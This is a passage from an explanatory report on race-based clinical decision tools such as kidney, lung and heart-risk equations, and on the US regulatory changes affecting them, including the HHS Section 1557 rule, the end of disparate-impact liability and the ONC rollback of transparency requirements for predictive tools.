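Compared with direct measurements of kidney function, the race-free creatinine equation's estimates are on average slightly too low for Black patients and slightly too high for everyone else, as expected of an equation that averages over groups. The old equation's estimates were slightly too high for Black patients, so accuracy alone didn't decide between the two. For a patient who needs a transplant, an estimate that is a little too low does less harm than one that is a little too high. The reverse can be true in other decisions. Doctors reduce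 the doses of some drugs when kidney function is low, for example, so an estimate that is too low can lead to too small a dose. The transplant study measured access to kidneys, not the accuracy of the equation.

Including race in the breast cancer score lowers the risk estimates for Asian women, so fewer of them would get extra imaging. A policy of using race-aware scores only when they bring minority patients more care therefore doesn't settle whether to use this one, because it meets that condition for Black women but not for Asian women.

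### Which tools have dropped race

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reported in November that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools. The table gives five prominent examples.

| Tool | What the race adjustment did | Likely effect on care | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function (eGFR) | Raised the estimate for Black patients | Later transplant listing | Laboratories phased out the old equation in 2022 |
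| Lung function (spirometry) | Lowered the level that counts as normal for Black patients | Fewer diagnoses and disability payments | The American Thoracic Society updated its recommendations |
| Vaginal birth after a caesarean | Lowered the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women | More repeat caesareans | Some health systems use a race-free calculator |
| Anaemia in pregnancy | Set a lower cut-off for Black women | Less treatment | Some health systems use one cut-off |
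| Heart disease (Pooled Cohort Equations) | Usually raised the estimated risk of Black patients | More statins | National guidelines switched to PREVENT in March 2026 |

The first four adjustments gave the affected patients less care or steered them towards surgery. The heart disease equations did the opposite, but critics objected to them too. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* warns that they may lead doctors to prescribe statins disproportionately to Black patients. Whether this is harmful depends on whether Black patients' risk really is higher. The three-disease study by Coots and colleagues can't settle that, because it assumed the race-aware estimates were correct.

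Nolen concludes from PREVENT that "once race was removed from the equation, the science got more accurate". But PREVENT and the old equations differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show that removing race improved accuracy. The old equations, for example, used data on people who enrolled in studies between 1968 and 1990.

The birth calculator's outcome label may also have been faulty. KFF reports that the calculator wrongly predicted a lower chance of successful vaginal birth for Black and Hispanic women, and that doctors performed more caesareans on them as a result. Whether a woman gives birth vaginally depends partly on when her doctor decides to operate. A race term fitted to past births could therefore reproduce doctors' past decisions, as one may have done in the hospital admission study, and lead doctors to repeat them.

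Local coalitions have done much of the work of removing race from clinical tools. Twelve health systems in the Philadelphia area dropped it from the first four tools in the table. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients there moved onto or up the kidney transplant list, and Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that 63 of them received a transplant in 2023. These figures have no comparison group, so some of the 63 might have received a kidney without the change.

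Removing race from clinical formulas is slow even where institutions agree to do it. In its first two years, a New York City coalition removed race from one of its three priority formulas across seven health systems. According to a brief for the California Health Care Foundation, many lesser-known race-based tools remain in health records, laboratory reference ranges and commercial software in California, and nobody keeps a consistent inventory of them. A hospital may therefore be using race adjustments without its managers knowing.

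Professional bodies have generally not rejected every use of race. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the American Medical Association has called for an end to the "misuse" of race in clinical algorithms, meaning its use as a proxy for genetic or biological ancestry. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) gives hospital leaders criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry in a model. It also notes that most of the evidence on bias concerns Black patients. That matters for diabetes, where leaving race out causes the largest errors for Asian patients.

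The US Preventive Services Task Force asks doctors to consider race rather than putting it into a formula. Its diabetes recommendation names groups in which to consider earlier screening but gives no starting age for most of them. Its lung cancer rule doesn't mention race. Its 2024 breast cancer recommendation gives all women at average risk the same schedule, a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74, although Black women are more likely to die of the disease. This avoids fixed racial cut-offs but leaves each doctor to guess how much earlier to start screening.

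### The federal rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term covers paper flowcharts as well as software. A BMI cut-off for diabetes testing would presumably count too.

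The rule prohibits discrimination through the use of a tool, but it doesn't ban race as an input. Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

This makes the rule poorly suited to finding errors in scores that don't use race. A diabetes score that uses age and BMI falls under the duty to identify because it uses age, but a hospital would see no reason in its inputs to check the estimates for Asian patients. A score that adds race to correct those estimates attracts attention because it uses race. The general prohibition applies to both scores, but a hospital would have to look beyond the inputs to discover that the first is miscalibrated.

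The provision on decision tools is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the one on decision tools, and states that the others remain in force.

Covered organisations had to comply with the duties to identify and reduce risks by 1 May 2025, but it is less clear whether anyone will enforce them. The American College of Radiology observed that the government's intentions had become uncertain because its priorities had changed, the department had undergone a large reorganisation and online guidance had been removed.

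A second change concerns unintentional discrimination. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS regulations under Title VI used to cover policies with a discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact, as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced a final rule ending liability for disparate impact under these regulations. According to LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, the department issued the rule without inviting public comment, and it took effect immediately.

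A diabetes score that leaves out race and misses Asian patients is a clear example of an unintended discriminatory effect. A score that includes race explicitly treats patients differently by race, which looks more like intentional discrimination, even though its purpose is accuracy. The July rule therefore probably lowers the legal risk of leaving race out but not the risk of including it. A cautious hospital lawyer might prefer the score without race, even though it is less accurate. However, the rule amends the Title VI regulations, not the provision on decision tools, and courts may have to decide how far claims about unintended effects survive under Section 1557.

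### Less information about how scores perform

Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about the scores they buy. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them the tool's intended population, its training data, how it was validated and how well it performs. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks. In October, ONC, the federal office for health information technology, issued a rule that ends both requirements on 28 December 2026 (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

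ONC justified the change by arguing that doctors rarely opened these descriptions while treating patients, that compliance was costly, and that safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the descriptions mainly serve the staff who choose and oversee software, not the doctors treating patients. Those staff would need this information to judge whether a score's estimates are likely to be accurate for their own patients.

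Nonalgorithmic notes that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The nondiscrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left for those tools, and its enforcement is in doubt. A hospital can still write the 31 facts into its contracts or check a score on its own records. A large health system with a data team can probably do both, but a small rural hospital may lack the bargaining power to get those contract terms and may have too few patients in each group to check the score.

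Checking calibration by race also requires data on race. In July 2025, Medicare stopped collecting some information on patients' race and ethnicity. Medicare rates dialysis centres by comparing deaths among their patients with the number it expects, a calculation that used to account for race and ethnicity. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that without this information, thousands of centres could appear to perform better or worse even if their care hasn't changed. A race-unaware risk score has the same averaging problem, but here the error affects the centre's reputation and may influence where patients seek treatment.

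Some states have gone further than the federal government. A 2024 Colorado law requires health care providers and insurers to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but KFF reported in April 2026 that legal challenges had delayed it. A December 2025 presidential order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

The European Union's AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process data on ethnic origin, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't require a score to be calibrated within ethnic groups. Data protection law otherwise tightly restricts the use of such data. Several European countries also don't routinely record ethnicity in health care, so developers there may lack the data to check a score by group even when the law permits it.
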